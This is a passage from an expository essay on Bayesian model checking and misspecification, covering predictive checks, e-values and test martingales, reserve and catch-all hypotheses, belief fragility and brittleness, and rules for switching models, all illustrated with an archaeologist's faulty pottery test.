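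A prior can also fail the prior predictive check because it is deliberately vague. Gelman and colleagues consider 100 measurements with an average of 5.1 and a largest value of 8.1. In their model, the measurements vary around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior allows that mean to be anywhere between −100,000 and 100,000. In the posterior predictive check, 15% of simulated data sets have a largest value above 8.1, so the fit is acceptable. In the prior predictive check, 8.1 is far too small. Gelman and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer the posterior check, since researchers often use vague priors for convenience and still get sensible answers.

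A very small p-value means that the model would hardly ever produce data like these. A large one is harder to interpret because, as Gelman and Shalizi point out, passing a check supports the model only if a false model would probably have failed it. If the laboratory has swapped its labels, for example, the archaeologist's data will pass every check of this kind.

### Choosing a statistic that can fail

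Some statistics can't reveal a problem because fitting the model guarantees a match. Suppose a second archaeologist doesn't trust the table and lets the share of positives be anything from 0 to 1, with a uniform prior. After 550 positives in 1,000 tests, she estimates a share of 0.55, and her simulated counts centre on 550. They would have centred on 300 if she had seen 300 positives. Her p-value for the count is therefore close to 0.5 whatever count she observes.

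She still assumes that the results are independent, and the count can't test that. She can test it with the number of times the result changes from one test to the next. Suppose the laboratory's equipment tends to repeat the previous result, so that the results change only 420 times. The table gives the average and standard deviation of each statistic in posterior predictive simulations.

| statistic | observed | first archaeologist (0.7 or 0.3) | second archaeologist (any fixed share) |
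|---|---|---|---|
| positives | 550 | 700 ± 14 | 550 ± 22 |
| changes of result | 420 | 420 ± 18 | 494 ± 16 |

The number of changes is more than four standard deviations below what the second archaeologist's model predicts, so this check reveals the dependence that the count missed. For the first archaeologist, the number is exactly what the fitted model predicts, although her model has the wrong share and wrongly assumes independence. This happens because a 70–30 split produces fewer changes than a 55–45 split, and streaks reduce the number by about the same amount. *Checking the asumption of independence in binomial trials using posterior predictive checking* extends a textbook check of independence to recruiting participants for a half-hour psychology study.

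The right statistic also depends on what the model is for. Gelman and colleagues mention models that estimate the total of some quantity in a population from a random sample. Some reasonable-looking models simulated samples whose totals were quite unlike the real sample's, and these models also estimated the population total poorly. They could still be excellent for estimating the population median.

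Plotting the simulated data can reveal problems that overall measures of misfit don't show. In another example from Gelman and colleagues, the data are deaths among people aged 35 to 64 who held a certain insurance policy. The model assumes that the death rate rises with age, and faster at older ages. Two overall measures gave p-values of 10% and 6%, which many analysts would accept. But the plots showed that most simulated death rates were too high at the oldest ages. Gelman and colleagues suggest that the insurer had screened out some high-risk older people, which would make the assumption wrong for its customers even if it were right for the population.

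### Using the data twice

A posterior predictive check tests a model on the same data used to fit it, which critics say makes the test too lenient. A p-value is *calibrated* if, when the model is true, it falls below 5% in 5% of cases, below 10% in 10% of cases, and so on. Tesso and Vehtari (2026) explain in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* that posterior predictive p-values generally lack this property and tend to bunch around one half. The second archaeologist's p-value for the count is an extreme case.

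The objection to using the data twice has little force against the first archaeologist's check, because her model allows only 0.7 or 0.3 and can't move towards 0.55 to fit the data. The objection matters more when a model has many adjustable parameters, or when the statistic is close to something the model estimates.

In *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), Andrew Gelman says that the bunching isn't a problem, because it concerns an aspect of the data that is "virtually automatically fit by the model." This is reasonable if the analyst knows which aspects the model fits this way and also checks others. In a complicated model, these aspects may be hard to identify, and then a p-value of 0.4 could mean either that the model fits well or that the check is useless.

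Another answer is to recalibrate the p-value, which Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005) do by double simulation in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*. They simulate many data sets from the model, run the whole check on each, and rank the p-value from the real data among the results. This rank is calibrated by construction, but the analyst has to refit the model to every simulated data set.

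Fitting the model to one part of the data and testing it on the rest is simpler. Dutta and Moran (2026) note in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* that such *holdout* checks are calibrated under standard conditions. They can also find errors that a check on the full data misses. Suppose the pot is British and the reagent works for 500 tests, giving 350 positives, then spoils and gives 275 positives in the next 500. If the second archaeologist fits the whole set, she gets a share of 0.625, which matches the total count. If she fits only the first half, she predicts about 350 positives in the second, and 275 is five standard deviations too low. The split has to follow the order of the tests, because a random split would put results from both good and spoiled reagent in each half.

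A holdout check fits the model to only part of the data, which can make errors harder to detect. But Tesso and Vehtari report that holdout checks detected errors more often than recalibrated posterior checks in experiments by Gemma Moran and colleagues.

Leave-one-out checks hold back much less data, because they predict each observation from all the others. The analyst records where each observation falls in its predicted distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model is right, these positions should be spread roughly evenly. If they cluster near 0 and 1, the predictions were too narrow. The positions aren't independent, however, because any two predictions use almost the same data. Tesso and Vehtari prove that this dependence matters in finite samples and varies with the model's complexity. Standard tests ignore it and so reject bad models less often than they should. Tesso and Vehtari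 instead combine separate tests, one at each point, in a way that allows for the dependence. In their experiments, this was much better at finding errors.

Dutta and Moran extend holdout checks to models that attach a hidden quantity to every observation. Many users fit these models with a simple prior for the hidden quantities, then generate new data from the hidden values that the fitted model assigns to real observations. In one simulation, the prior described a single cluster of hidden values when there were two. Data generated from the prior failed the holdout check, but data generated from the fitted hidden values passed. So passing the check with fitted values shows that the whole procedure produces realistic data, at least in the respect tested, even when one of the model's assumptions is false.

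### Checking while the data arrive

Checking the fit repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely than checking it once. Suppose A is true and the archaeologist checks the count after every 100 tests, up to 1,000, and raises the alarm whenever the p-value is below 5%. She has about a 19% chance of raising at least one false alarm. If she checked after every test and never stopped, she would eventually raise one with probability 1, because however many standard deviations she chose as a limit, the count would almost surely be further than that from its average at some point.

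A running likelihood ratio avoids this problem. Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2011), in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, use one to test whether a coin is fair, and the same method works for the 0.7 in the table. The rival hypothesis is deliberately broad and treats every share of "a" between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If k of the first t signals are "a", the ratio of the sequence's probability under this rival to its probability under A is

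E = [k! (t − k)! / (t + 1)!] / [0.7ᵏ · 0.3ᵗ⁻ᵏ]

The ratio is 1 before any signals arrive. The rival gives the first "a" a probability of 0.5, while A gives it 0.7, so an "a" lowers the ratio to 0.71 and a "b" raises it to 1.67. If A is true, the average ratio after one signal is 0.7 · 0.71 + 0.3 · 1.67 = 1. At every later step, the average of the next ratio also equals the current ratio, so the ratio is a martingale. Shafer and colleagues call it a *test martingale* because it starts at 1 and can't become negative. They compare it to the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against A at the odds A implies.

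In 1939 Jean Ville proved that, if A is true, the probability that such a ratio *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the example of a series of fair bets, in which the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half. An archaeologist who raises the alarm when E reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often she checks and however long she continues.

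That tests only A, and A may be false simply because the pot is Italian. To test the whole table, she computes the same ratio for B and raises the alarm only if both ratios reach 20. The smaller of the two is an *e-process*, and its values are *e-values*. Ville's guarantee then holds whichever parameter value is true, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains. With the spoiled reagent, A's ratio is the smaller. If positives arrive at exactly their average rate, it changes as follows.

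| signals | "a" signals | odds for A over B | running ratio against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 5.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 55 | 4,800 | 18 |
| 200 | 110 | 23 million | 1,900 |
| 1,000 | 550 | 6 × 10³⁶ | 2 × 10²⁰ |

The ratio passes 20 after about 103 tests, when the odds for Britain are already around 6,000 to 1. The alarm here comes too late to prevent her from becoming confident, but before she has done many more tests.

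The freedom to look at any time makes her test less sensitive. After 100 tests, a single check planned in advance would give a p-value of about 0.001. The running ratio is 18, and its reciprocal, which serves as a p-value valid at any time, is 0.055. For the fair coin, Shafer and colleagues compare the ranges of counts that each method would accept at the 1% level. Between 100 and 10,000 tosses, the range for the running method is less than twice as wide as the range for a fixed number of tosses.

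The archaeologist can reduce the number of tests she needs. If she suspects a spoiled reagent and bets on exactly 55% positives, the ratio reaches 20 after about 60 tests. It would grow more slowly if the true share were higher than 55%, and it would shrink if the share were above about 63%. She could also lower the threshold by committing to a maximum number of tests. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that 20 is then stricter than necessary. She may still stop before the maximum, but she may lose the 5% guarantee if she continues past it.

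The broad rival here concerns only the share of positives, so if results came in streaks but 70% of them were positive, the ratio against A would usually stay low. She could detect streaks by betting that each result will repeat the previous one, and the same limit on false alarms would apply. But she should choose the betting rule before she starts. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that Ville's inequality by itself doesn't justify changing the later experiment or the test martingale.

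A ratio can also rise and then fall back. Shafer and colleagues simulated 10,000 tosses of a coin that landed heads about 63% of the time, and compared the hypotheses of 50% and 75% heads. The ratio in favour of 75% rose above 10¹⁵, fell to about 10⁻¹⁵, and ended at 2.2. Its highest value was good evidence against 50%, and its lowest was good evidence against 75%. Both hypotheses were false, so rejecting either would have been correct, but the final value alone doesn't show the earlier evidence against them.

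The guarantee doesn't help readers judge results that were selected for publication. If A is true, an archaeologist who plans to stop and report only when the ratio reaches 20 has at least a 95% chance of never reporting anything. But any report that did appear would be an alarm, so readers would see only alarms. As Shafer and colleagues point out, the reported value counts as a p-value only if readers would have heard the result whatever it was.

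### Rejecting a model without a replacement

Many Bayesians object to testing a model on its own. In *The Philosophy of Statistics*, Lindley (2000) argues that rejecting a model "is not a reality except in comparison with an alternative" that seems better. He compares models to election candidates and says that people who refuse to vote because no candidate satisfies them have missed the point, since they should choose the best one "even if awful." Mark Schervish wrote that tests without an alternative have no role in the Bayesian framework, and that anyone willing to consider further models should add them to the list and compute their posterior probabilities.

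Lindley also objects to tail areas. A p-value is a probability of data given the model, and readers easily mistake it for the probability of the model given the data. It also includes the probabilities of results that never occurred, although only the observed data matter under Bayes' rule. The archaeologist saw exactly 550 positives, but her p-value adds the probabilities of 549, 548 and every lower count.

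In the running example, the unobserved counts make almost no difference. If A is true, the probability of exactly 550 positives is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, and including all the lower counts only doubles it. But Lindley is right that a small probability means little without something to compare it with. Even the most probable count, 700, has a probability of less than 3%, and with a million tests the most probable count would be below 0.1%. A tail area compares the observed data with other data the same model could have produced, whereas Lindley wants a comparison with other models.

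The running likelihood ratio partly satisfies him, because it uses only the data observed so far and compares A with an explicit rival. But the rival is just a way of placing bets, and the archaeologist doesn't have to believe it or give it a prior probability.

Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list all the alternatives. They write that however many models they have thought of, there have always been others they couldn't dismiss. They describe the gap between the scientist and the idealised Bayesian agent as a "principal-agent problem", the economists' term for the difficulty of hiring someone whose work you can't fully monitor. The Bayesian agent can only move probability among the models it was given, so the scientist has to check its work with a method the agent doesn't use.

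Box had already divided the work in a similar way. *Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) argues that science alternates between estimation and criticism. In his view, Bayes' rule completely solves the problem of estimation, but the essential part of criticism needs frequency calculations, because Bayesian conclusions always depend on the model being right. *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (Bailey and Box, 1980) draws the practical rule that the posterior should be used only after a predictive check has failed to discredit the model. If the archaeologist followed this rule, she would not report her odds of 6 × 10³⁶ to 1.

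Gelman, Meng and Stern argue that a model can be rejected even when there is no alternative, just as a consumer can refuse a defective product even if the shop has nothing else. In one of their examples, a brain scan sorts gamma rays into 22,464 bins. If the model were right, a standard measure of misfit should have been no more than about 23,000, but for the best-fitting image it was about 30,000. They called this "unquestionably a rejection" and only then listed possible causes, such as dependence between the counts or an error in the assumed link between the image and the detectors. Gelman and Shalizi point out that by 1900 physicists knew Newtonian physics had serious problems with the orbit of Mercury and several other matters, although they did not yet have relativity or quantum mechanics.

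In another of their cases, Gelman and Gary King were studying how redrawing electoral districts affects one party's advantage over the other. They began with the usual model, which assumes that redrawing shifts this advantage by the same amount everywhere. A graph showed that the model didn't fit, so they let the effect depend on how large the advantage had been before. The new model showed that redrawing mainly reduced the existing advantage, whichever party held it. The poor fit made them look for a better model, though Lindley could correctly answer that they drew their conclusion only after they had one.

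In practice, Lindley's own method is closer to this than his principle suggests. He describes someone who notices that a sequence of 0s and 1s has few but long runs, and asks whether each digit depends on the one before. If there is a plausible reason for such dependence, the person adds it to the model. This person is doing the check on changes of result by eye, and again notices the misfit before considering an alternative. Lindley's next example is a sequence in which 1s appear only at prime-numbered positions. He says you would find no reason for this pattern and would "accept the extraordinary thing that has happened."

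Gelman and Shalizi would treat the prime numbers as a reason to doubt the model even if nobody could explain them. Their advice is better for the archaeologist. Lindley's voter has to choose from a fixed list of candidates, but the archaeologist can decline to name an origin, or test a pot whose origin she already knows. Even if she hasn't thought of spoiled reagent, she can see that 550 positives are far too few for a British pot and far too many for an Italian one.

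## Giving other signal models some prior probability

The archaeologist could have protected herself before the first test by giving some prior probability to the possibility that the test was faulty. She didn't need to foresee that the reagent would be spoiled. She could have kept 99% of her prior on the table with 0.7 and 0.3 and put the other 1% on a reserve model. In the reserve model, the test comes out positive at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on the pot's origin, and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

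### A reserve of 1%

If k of the first t signals are "a", Bayes' rule gives

odds of reserve against table = (0.01/0.99) · [k! (t − k)! / (t + 1)!] / [½ · 0.7ᵏ · 0.3ᵗ⁻ᵏ + ½ · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7ᵗ⁻ᵏ]

The second factor compares the probability of the sequence under the two models. Its numerator is the broad rival from the running likelihood ratio, which served there only as a way of placing bets. Now the rival has a prior probability, so it can change what she believes about the pot. Signals from an uninformative test leave the origin at even odds, so

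P(A) = P(table) · P(A | table) + P(reserve) · ½

Suppose every signal is "a". Belief in A rises to 98% after seven signals, then falls. The reserve becomes more probable than the table at the 20th signal, when belief in A is down to 73%. Belief in A is 52% after 30 signals. The predicted probability of "a", which could never exceed 0.7 under the table alone, reaches 0.99 after 100 signals.

The misfit is milder in the running case, so the reserve takes longer to overtake the table. If exactly 55% of signals are positive, this takes about 122 signals.

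| signals | "a" signals | probability of the reserve | belief in A | forecast for "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 11 | 1.2% | 84% | 0.64 |
| 60 | 33 | 6% | 96% | 0.69 |
| 100 | 55 | 27% | 87% | 0.66 |
| 200 | 110 | 97% | 51% | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 550 | nearly 100% | 50% | 0.55 |

She still becomes wrongly confident, but only temporarily. After 1,000 tests she forecasts well and has learned nothing about the pot, which is correct because the test carries no information about it.

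A much smaller reserve would also overtake the table, though later. With one in a million instead of 1%, it would do so at the 48th signal of the all-"a" sequence and after about 317 signals in the running case. If the test works, the reserve lowers belief in A only slightly. When 70 of 100 tests are positive, the 1% reserve shrinks to about 0.2% and belief in A is 99.9%. Her odds for A are then about 870 to 1, whereas the table alone would give 5 × 10¹⁴ to 1, a figure few laboratories could justify.

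But her conclusion depends heavily on what the reserve assumes about the parameter. Suppose she had allowed any rate above one half for British pots and any rate below one half for Italian ones. After 550 positives in 1,000 tests, this version of the reserve would also forecast 0.55, but it would put the probability of Britain at about 99.9%. She can't tell from the test results which version is right, because both fit them equally well.

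### When every frequency is possible

Acemoglu and colleagues study this kind of learner in general. Their learner has *full support*: for each parameter value, her prior has a positive density at every possible long-run frequency of "a". Write f_A(ρ) for the density she gives to frequency ρ if A is true, and f_B(ρ) for the density if B is true. Her forecasts then follow the observed frequency, unlike those of the standard learner, and her belief about the parameter converges to

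P(A | data) = 1 / [1 + (P(B)/P(A)) · f_B(ρ)/f_A(ρ)]

In the standard model, the likelihood ratio is a number raised to the power t, so it grows without limit. Here the limiting ratio does not depend on t. The learner can work out the frequency ρ from a very long sequence, but her only evidence about the parameter is then how plausible she found ρ under A compared with B before she started. If both densities are positive at ρ, her belief stops short of certainty.

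Their main example is a smoothed version of the 1% reserve. The learner assigns probability 1 − ε to the signal's precision lying in a band of width λ around some value, and probability ε to its being anything at all. With a band from 0.69 to 0.71, an ε of 1% and an even prior, the odds for A level off at about 5,000 to 1 if the long-run frequency falls inside the band. At a frequency of 0.55 the two densities are equal, so she returns to even odds.

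Her model is no longer identifiable, because the same frequency can now arise under either parameter value. As ε and λ shrink, though, she becomes almost certain in advance that the frequency will fall where she expects it and that she will learn the parameter. Acemoglu and colleagues prove in general that a tiny doubt about the signal model barely affects a learner's confidence that she herself will find the truth.

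### Two learners who expect to disagree

Her confidence that someone else will find it too is much more fragile. Suppose one learner starts with a probability of 1/3 for A and thinks the precision is within half a percentage point of 0.70. Another starts at 2/3 and thinks it is within half a point of 0.72. Each assigns 1% probability to the signals being uninformative.

| long-run frequency of "a" | first learner's belief in A | second learner's belief in A |
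|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | nearly 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.72 | 1/3 | nearly 1 |
| 0.55 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.30 | nearly 0 | 2/3 |
| 0.28 | 1/3 | nearly 0 |

At a frequency of 0.70, the first learner thinks the test is working as expected and the second thinks it is broken. Since their bands don't overlap, at least one of them always falls back on the prior. In the limit of small ε and λ, their beliefs stay at least 1/3 apart at every frequency, and both learners know this before the first signal. This holds however close the bands are, provided they are narrow enough not to touch.

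The fragility theorem extends the example to every standard model with finitely many parameter values and signals. No matter how the learners interpret the signals, Acemoglu and colleagues can construct a vanishingly small doubt that leaves both almost certain they will disagree substantially and permanently. This undermines the economists' argument that shared experience brings beliefs together.

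Expecting to disagree can change behaviour. In their trading example, an asset will pay 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. The owner gives A a probability of 1/3, and a buyer who gives it 2/3 can make take-it-or-leave-it offers before or after both see the signals. Buying at once for 1/3 gives the buyer an expected gain of 1/3. If the buyer expects to learn the truth while the owner learns nothing, the buyer does better to wait and buy, still for 1/3, only if A is true. The expected gain is then 2/3 · 2/3 = 4/9. In the standard model the two would agree after the signals, so waiting would gain the buyer nothing and they would trade immediately.

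The theorem shows that some tiny doubts have this effect, but not that all do. Two learners with identical beliefs about the signals and the parameter will always agree. The example also relies on beliefs with sharp edges, since each learner is sure of the precision to within half a point while a colleague is just as sure of a different figure. Smoother beliefs may or may not have the same effect, depending on how quickly a learner's density falls off as frequencies get further from the one she expects.

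Suppose two learners start with even odds between A and B, but one expects a precision of about 0.6 and the other about 0.8. If the frequency turns out to be 0.6, it is 0.2 away from what the second learner expects under A and 0.4 away from what they expect under B. If the density falls off with the square of the distance, A is four times as plausible as B, so the second learner ends up about 80% confident in A while the first is almost certain. Concentrating both densities more tightly doesn't close this gap when they fall off polynomially, as here. If they fall off exponentially or faster, as normal densities do, the tails become more informative as the densities narrow. With a normal density and a standard deviation of 0.05, the second learner's odds for A are about 26 billion to 1.

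So agreement survives a small doubt if the tails are thin, but not if they are fat. Fat tails arise naturally when a learner who would otherwise use a thin-tailed distribution is unsure how wide it should be. For example, a normal distribution with an uncertain variance can become a t-distribution, which has polynomial tails.

Disagreement can also take a long time to appear. Two archaeologists use the same table and the same 1% reserve, but one starts at 1/3 for Britain and the other at 2/3. With the spoiled reagent, their beliefs are 93% and 98% after 60 tests, and an observer would conclude that the evidence had settled the question. After 200 tests, their beliefs are back at 34% and 68%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that if the learners would agree in the standard model, a small enough doubt lets them stay close for as long as one likes before they separate. In their example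 with bands, the expected gap between learners who start 1/3 apart first shrinks and later rises towards 5/9. Even with ε and λ at about one in a thousand, the gap starts to grow rapidly after roughly 30 signals.

All this assumes that each learner tracks how her beliefs about the parameter and the source depend on each other. *Dimensionality and Disagreement* (Loh and Phelan, 2019) considers people who store the two beliefs as separate numbers. Suppose growth depends on both the underlying economy and a stimulus programme, and two economists see only whether growth was good, middling or bad. Each factor succeeds in 80% of quarters if it is strong and 20% if it is weak, and middling growth means that exactly one succeeded. The first economist gives the economy a 60% chance of being strong and the stimulus 40%, while the second gives the economy 40% and the stimulus 60%. After one middling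 quarter, the first moves to 63% for the economy and 37% for the stimulus, and the second moves to 37% and 63%.

If the economists keep treating the two questions as independent, a long run of middling quarters will make them certain of opposite answers. An economist who instead tracked the probability of each combination of answers would learn that exactly one factor is strong, but not which one. If she started from the first economist's beliefs, her probability that the economy is the strong factor would stop at 69%. Learners who give other signal models some prior probability therefore also have to remember why they came to doubt the source, which takes more bookkeeping than a separate rating for its reliability.

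### A catch-all without a likelihood

The reserve covers only fixed rates, so it would miss streaks, for instance. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed a *catch-all* hypothesis, that none of the hypotheses under serious consideration is true. Setting aside some probability for it would cover possibilities nobody has thought of and satisfy Cromwell's rule, but Shimony advised against giving it a numerical prior.

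A "none of the above" hypothesis needs a likelihood as well as a prior, and the likelihood is the bigger problem. In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) describe a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for *Salmonella*. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five dishes she orders test positive. The chance of this is 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for a careless one, so the evidence favours carelessness by more than three million to one. But her assumptions don't give the chance of five positives if neither hypothesis is true.

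Nobody can say how probable five positives are under the catch-all, and the inspector's conclusion can depend heavily on it. Suppose she gives the catch-all a prior of 1% and splits the rest evenly between the two hypotheses about the kitchen. She should then be practically certain that the kitchen is careless if five positives are impossible under the catch-all, but give carelessness less than 2% if they are inevitable. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore leave both the prior and the likelihood of the catch-all as unspecified symbols in one version of their theory. The symbols cancel when the inspector compares the two hypotheses, but she can no longer compute how probable either one is.

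### Adding a hypothesis midway

The inspector then thinks of a new hypothesis, that her test strips may be contaminated, so that everything tests positive. She takes some prior probability from the catch-all, gives it to the new hypothesis, and recalculates as if that hypothesis had been there from the start, an approach Wenmackers and Romeijn call *open-minded Bayesianism*. Even a prior of 1% rises to about 98%, because contaminated strips make the five positives certain. The odds between the careful and the careless kitchen don't change. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) makes the same point about Lindley's advice to enlarge the set of models when a new one comes to mind, which he called "extending the conversation".

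This matches how people reason about a surprising result, and it avoids the need to foresee everything. Sterkenburg and de Heide ask whether it also preserves the guarantee that a learner who has the true hypothesis on her list will eventually forecast correctly. The guarantee can fail if she keeps adding false hypotheses, but it holds if she adds only finitely many more, because after the last addition she is an ordinary Bayesian.

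The danger comes from hypotheses made to fit past data. Suppose a coin is fair and the learner already considers that hypothesis. After 20 tosses, someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly those 20 results and will now favour heads. The fair-coin hypothesis gives the 20 results a probability of about one in a million, and the new one gives them probability 1, so a prior of about one in a million is enough to make the new hypothesis about as probable as the fair-coin one. The next tailored hypothesis can have an even smaller prior if more tosses pass before someone proposes it. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that a stream of such hypotheses can distort the forecasts forever, even if their priors add up to a fixed, limited amount.

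Their remedy is to stop old data from counting in favor of new hypotheses. When the learner adds a hypothesis to her list, she treats it as if it had forecast the past signals exactly as well as she did, so its probability at that moment equals its prior. If the total prior given to new hypotheses is limited, her forecasts of the next signal almost surely converge to the true chances once the true hypothesis is on the list, whatever rule generates the others. They leave open whether her forecasts of the whole infinite future also converge.

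Ignoring old data is safe but wastes evidence. The inspector's five positives no longer support contaminated strips, and with a prior of 1% she needs three more before that hypothesis draws level with the careless kitchen. If the archaeologist thinks of a 55% positive rate only after 1,000 tests and gives it 1%, she needs about 92 further tests, although the 1,000 she already has are overwhelming evidence. Choosing 55% after seeing 55% does exaggerate the support for the hypothesis, but only by a factor of about 25 compared with a reserve spread over all rates. The tailored coin hypothesis, by contrast, gets its entire advantage from hindsight. Ignoring old data treats both cases alike.

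A prior that penalised tailoring directly would be more discriminating. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recommends giving every hypothesis H, old or new, the prior 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes H. A hypothesis that lists 20 random tosses needs about 20 bits for the list, which lowers its prior by a factor of about a million and cancels what it gains by fitting them. A single rate such as 55% takes far fewer bits to describe. But no program can compute K in general, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that computable approximations to this prior lose the guarantee of convergence. Learners can then hope to converge only if they share substantive assumptions about the world, which people who choose their priors subjectively already had to accept.

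### Priors that come close to the truth and still miss it

If there are two possible signals, the draws are independent and the source is stable, a learner whose prior has full support over frequencies always finds the true frequency. But with infinitely many possible signals, her beliefs can move away from the true distribution even when her prior puts weight arbitrarily close to it. The statistician David Freedman published the first examples of this in 1963.

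A simplified example shows how this happens. Signals are positive whole numbers, and the true probability of each number n is 2⁻ⁿ. The learner gives almost all her prior to a wrong distribution W, which assigns n probability 3 × 4⁻ⁿ. She divides the rest among truncated copies of the true distribution. The copy with cut-off k agrees with the true probabilities below k, puts all the remaining probability on k, and makes larger numbers impossible. For large k, it is almost identical to the true distribution. She gives successive copies prior weights of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻⁶⁴ and so on, multiplying the exponent by four each time.

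Eventually a number larger than k appears and rules out the copy with cut-off k. After 1,000 signals the largest number so far is typically around 10, so only copies with cut-offs of about 10 or more remain possible. They fit the data better than W by a factor of roughly 10¹²⁵, but their combined prior is around 10 to the power of minus one million. The posterior therefore favours W over the copies, and increasingly so as more signals arrive. The KL divergence from the truth to W is 0.29, while the divergence to every truncated copy is infinite because each copy excludes signals that occur. The prior gives positive probability to models as close as one likes to the truth in the ordinary sense, but it fails the first condition of Schwartz's theorem.

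The weights in this construction are absurd, but Persi Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1986 that learning can also fail in a more natural problem. A learner estimates an unknown quantity from measurements with symmetric errors. She doesn't know the distribution of the errors and gives it a standard, very broad prior. For some true error distributions, her estimate keeps swinging between two wrong values however many measurements she takes. In models this large, it is hard to tell whether a prior will lead to the right answer. Acemoglu and colleagues trace Freedman's failure to the tails of the signal distribution, which can strongly affect the posterior but have little effect on whether two distributions count as close.

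### Brittleness, and how much it matters

Two priors that are nearly identical in the ordinary sense might still lead to opposite conclusions. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) prove in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that this can happen to almost any model with continuous data. For any tolerance, however small, if the measurements are precise enough, changing the model within that tolerance can move the posterior estimate to anywhere in the range the original model allowed, whatever the data and however many there are.

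Their simplest example has a single measurement of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model whose parameter θ controls whether the distribution leans towards 0 or towards 1. By symmetry, the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. They then change the model by reducing the density in a tiny gap around 0.5 to a billionth of what it was, for all θ below 0.999. This hardly changes the distributions because the gap is so narrow. But the measurement fell inside the gap, so it is now far more probable if θ is above 0.999, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1. A different gap would move the estimate to nearly 0.

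One objection is that nobody knows where to cut until they have seen the measurement. Owhadi and colleagues reply that statisticians usually test sensitivity by looking for the worst prior in a set, which always depends on the data, so the objection would rule out that method too. This is a fair answer to those statisticians, but the problem is less worrying for a scientist who fixed her model in advance, since she had no reason to put a gap there.

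Owhadi and colleagues also address the objection that the altered models make the observed data extremely improbable, by limiting how much the probability of the data may vary. In one problem, the largest possible estimate before seeing the data is 0.5. If the probability of the data must be the same under every allowed distribution, the largest estimate afterwards is still 0.5, but no one can learn anything from the data. If the probability may differ from a reference value by a factor of up to 2 in either direction, the largest estimate rises to 0.8, and with a factor of 10 it rises to 0.99. They conclude that learning and robustness conflict, because a learner can only learn from data that some hypotheses make more probable than others.

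The theorem concerns worst cases, and Owhadi and colleagues accept that such bounds aren't the only measure of robustness. Another is how much the conclusions vary over the data sets that might plausibly arise. The theorem also requires outcomes that become arbitrarily improbable as measurements get finer, so it doesn't apply to tests with only two possible results. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) adds that the problem "does not appear to be primarily due to the Bayesian methodology", so abandoning Bayes' rule would not by itself remove it.

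The archaeologist's two-result test is still sensitive in a related way. Owhadi and colleagues point out that if a prior excludes the truth, moving an arbitrarily small share of it onto the truth is enough to make the learner converge there. Her 1% reserve does this, changing the prior by only 0.01, yet after 1,000 tests the odds are even instead of 6 × 10³⁶ to 1. Unlike someone who cuts a gap around a known measurement, she chooses the change before the first test, and her reason, that reagents sometimes spoil, doesn't depend on the results.

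## Deciding when to replace the model, and what people do

The archaeologist's reserve model protected her because she gave it some probability before the first test. Economists have also studied learners who rely on one model at a time and replace it when it does badly enough. Such a learner has to decide what counts as badly enough and which model to adopt next. Suppose the archaeologist's two candidates are her table, with even odds on the pot's origin, and the reserve model, in which the test is uninformative.

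### Improbable news as a trigger

*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva 2010; journal version 2012) describes a learner who can imagine several theories but uses only the one she finds most probable. Each theory assigns a probability to everything she might observe. She sets a threshold ε, say one in a thousand, and treats news as follows.

1. Find the probability that her current theory gave to the news.
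2. If it is above ε, keep the theory and update it by Bayes' rule.
3. If it is ε or lower, go back to the probabilities she first gave the theories and multiply each by the probability that theory gave to the news. Adopt the theory with the largest product and update it by Bayes' rule.

Ortoleva's example is an investor whose economic model made a financial crisis very unlikely. When the crisis comes, she could keep updating within the model, but she may well conclude that the model was wrong. In Ortoleva's theory, she reconsiders her model after news to which it gave a probability of ε or less. If ε is zero, she follows Bayes' rule except after news she had thought impossible, where the rule gives no answer and she chooses a new model.

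The effect of the threshold depends on what the archaeologist counts as news. If she counts each test result separately, its probability under her table is never below 0.3, so she never reconsiders. If she counts the exact sequence of results so far, she always reconsiders eventually, because each new result multiplies the sequence's probability by 0.7 at most, and no sequence of 18 results has a probability above one in a thousand. She crosses the threshold at about the ninth test with the spoiled reagent and at about the eleventh with a working test and a British pot, so crossing it is almost no evidence about whether the table is right.

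A false alarm does little harm, because step 3 compares the theories. If she began with 99% on the table and 1% on the reserve, she picks the table again after the ninth test. From then on every sequence is below the threshold, so she repeats the comparison after each result and uses whichever model is more probable. With the spoiled reagent, she changes to the reserve after about 122 tests. Her odds for Britain, which have reached about 31,000 to 1 by then, drop to even in one step. A Bayesian who averaged the two models would then be at about 75% for Britain.

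The threshold is useful only if the news is something like a count of positives at least as far from the expected count as the one she observed. With the spoiled reagent, she would then cross the threshold soon after the hundredth test.

### A better-fitting rival as a trigger

In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), the learner abandons a model only for a rival that has done better on the same data.

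1. For each model, compute the probability of all the data so far, averaged over the model's parameter values using their prior weights.
2. Divide the rival's figure by the current model's. The result is the *Bayes factor*.
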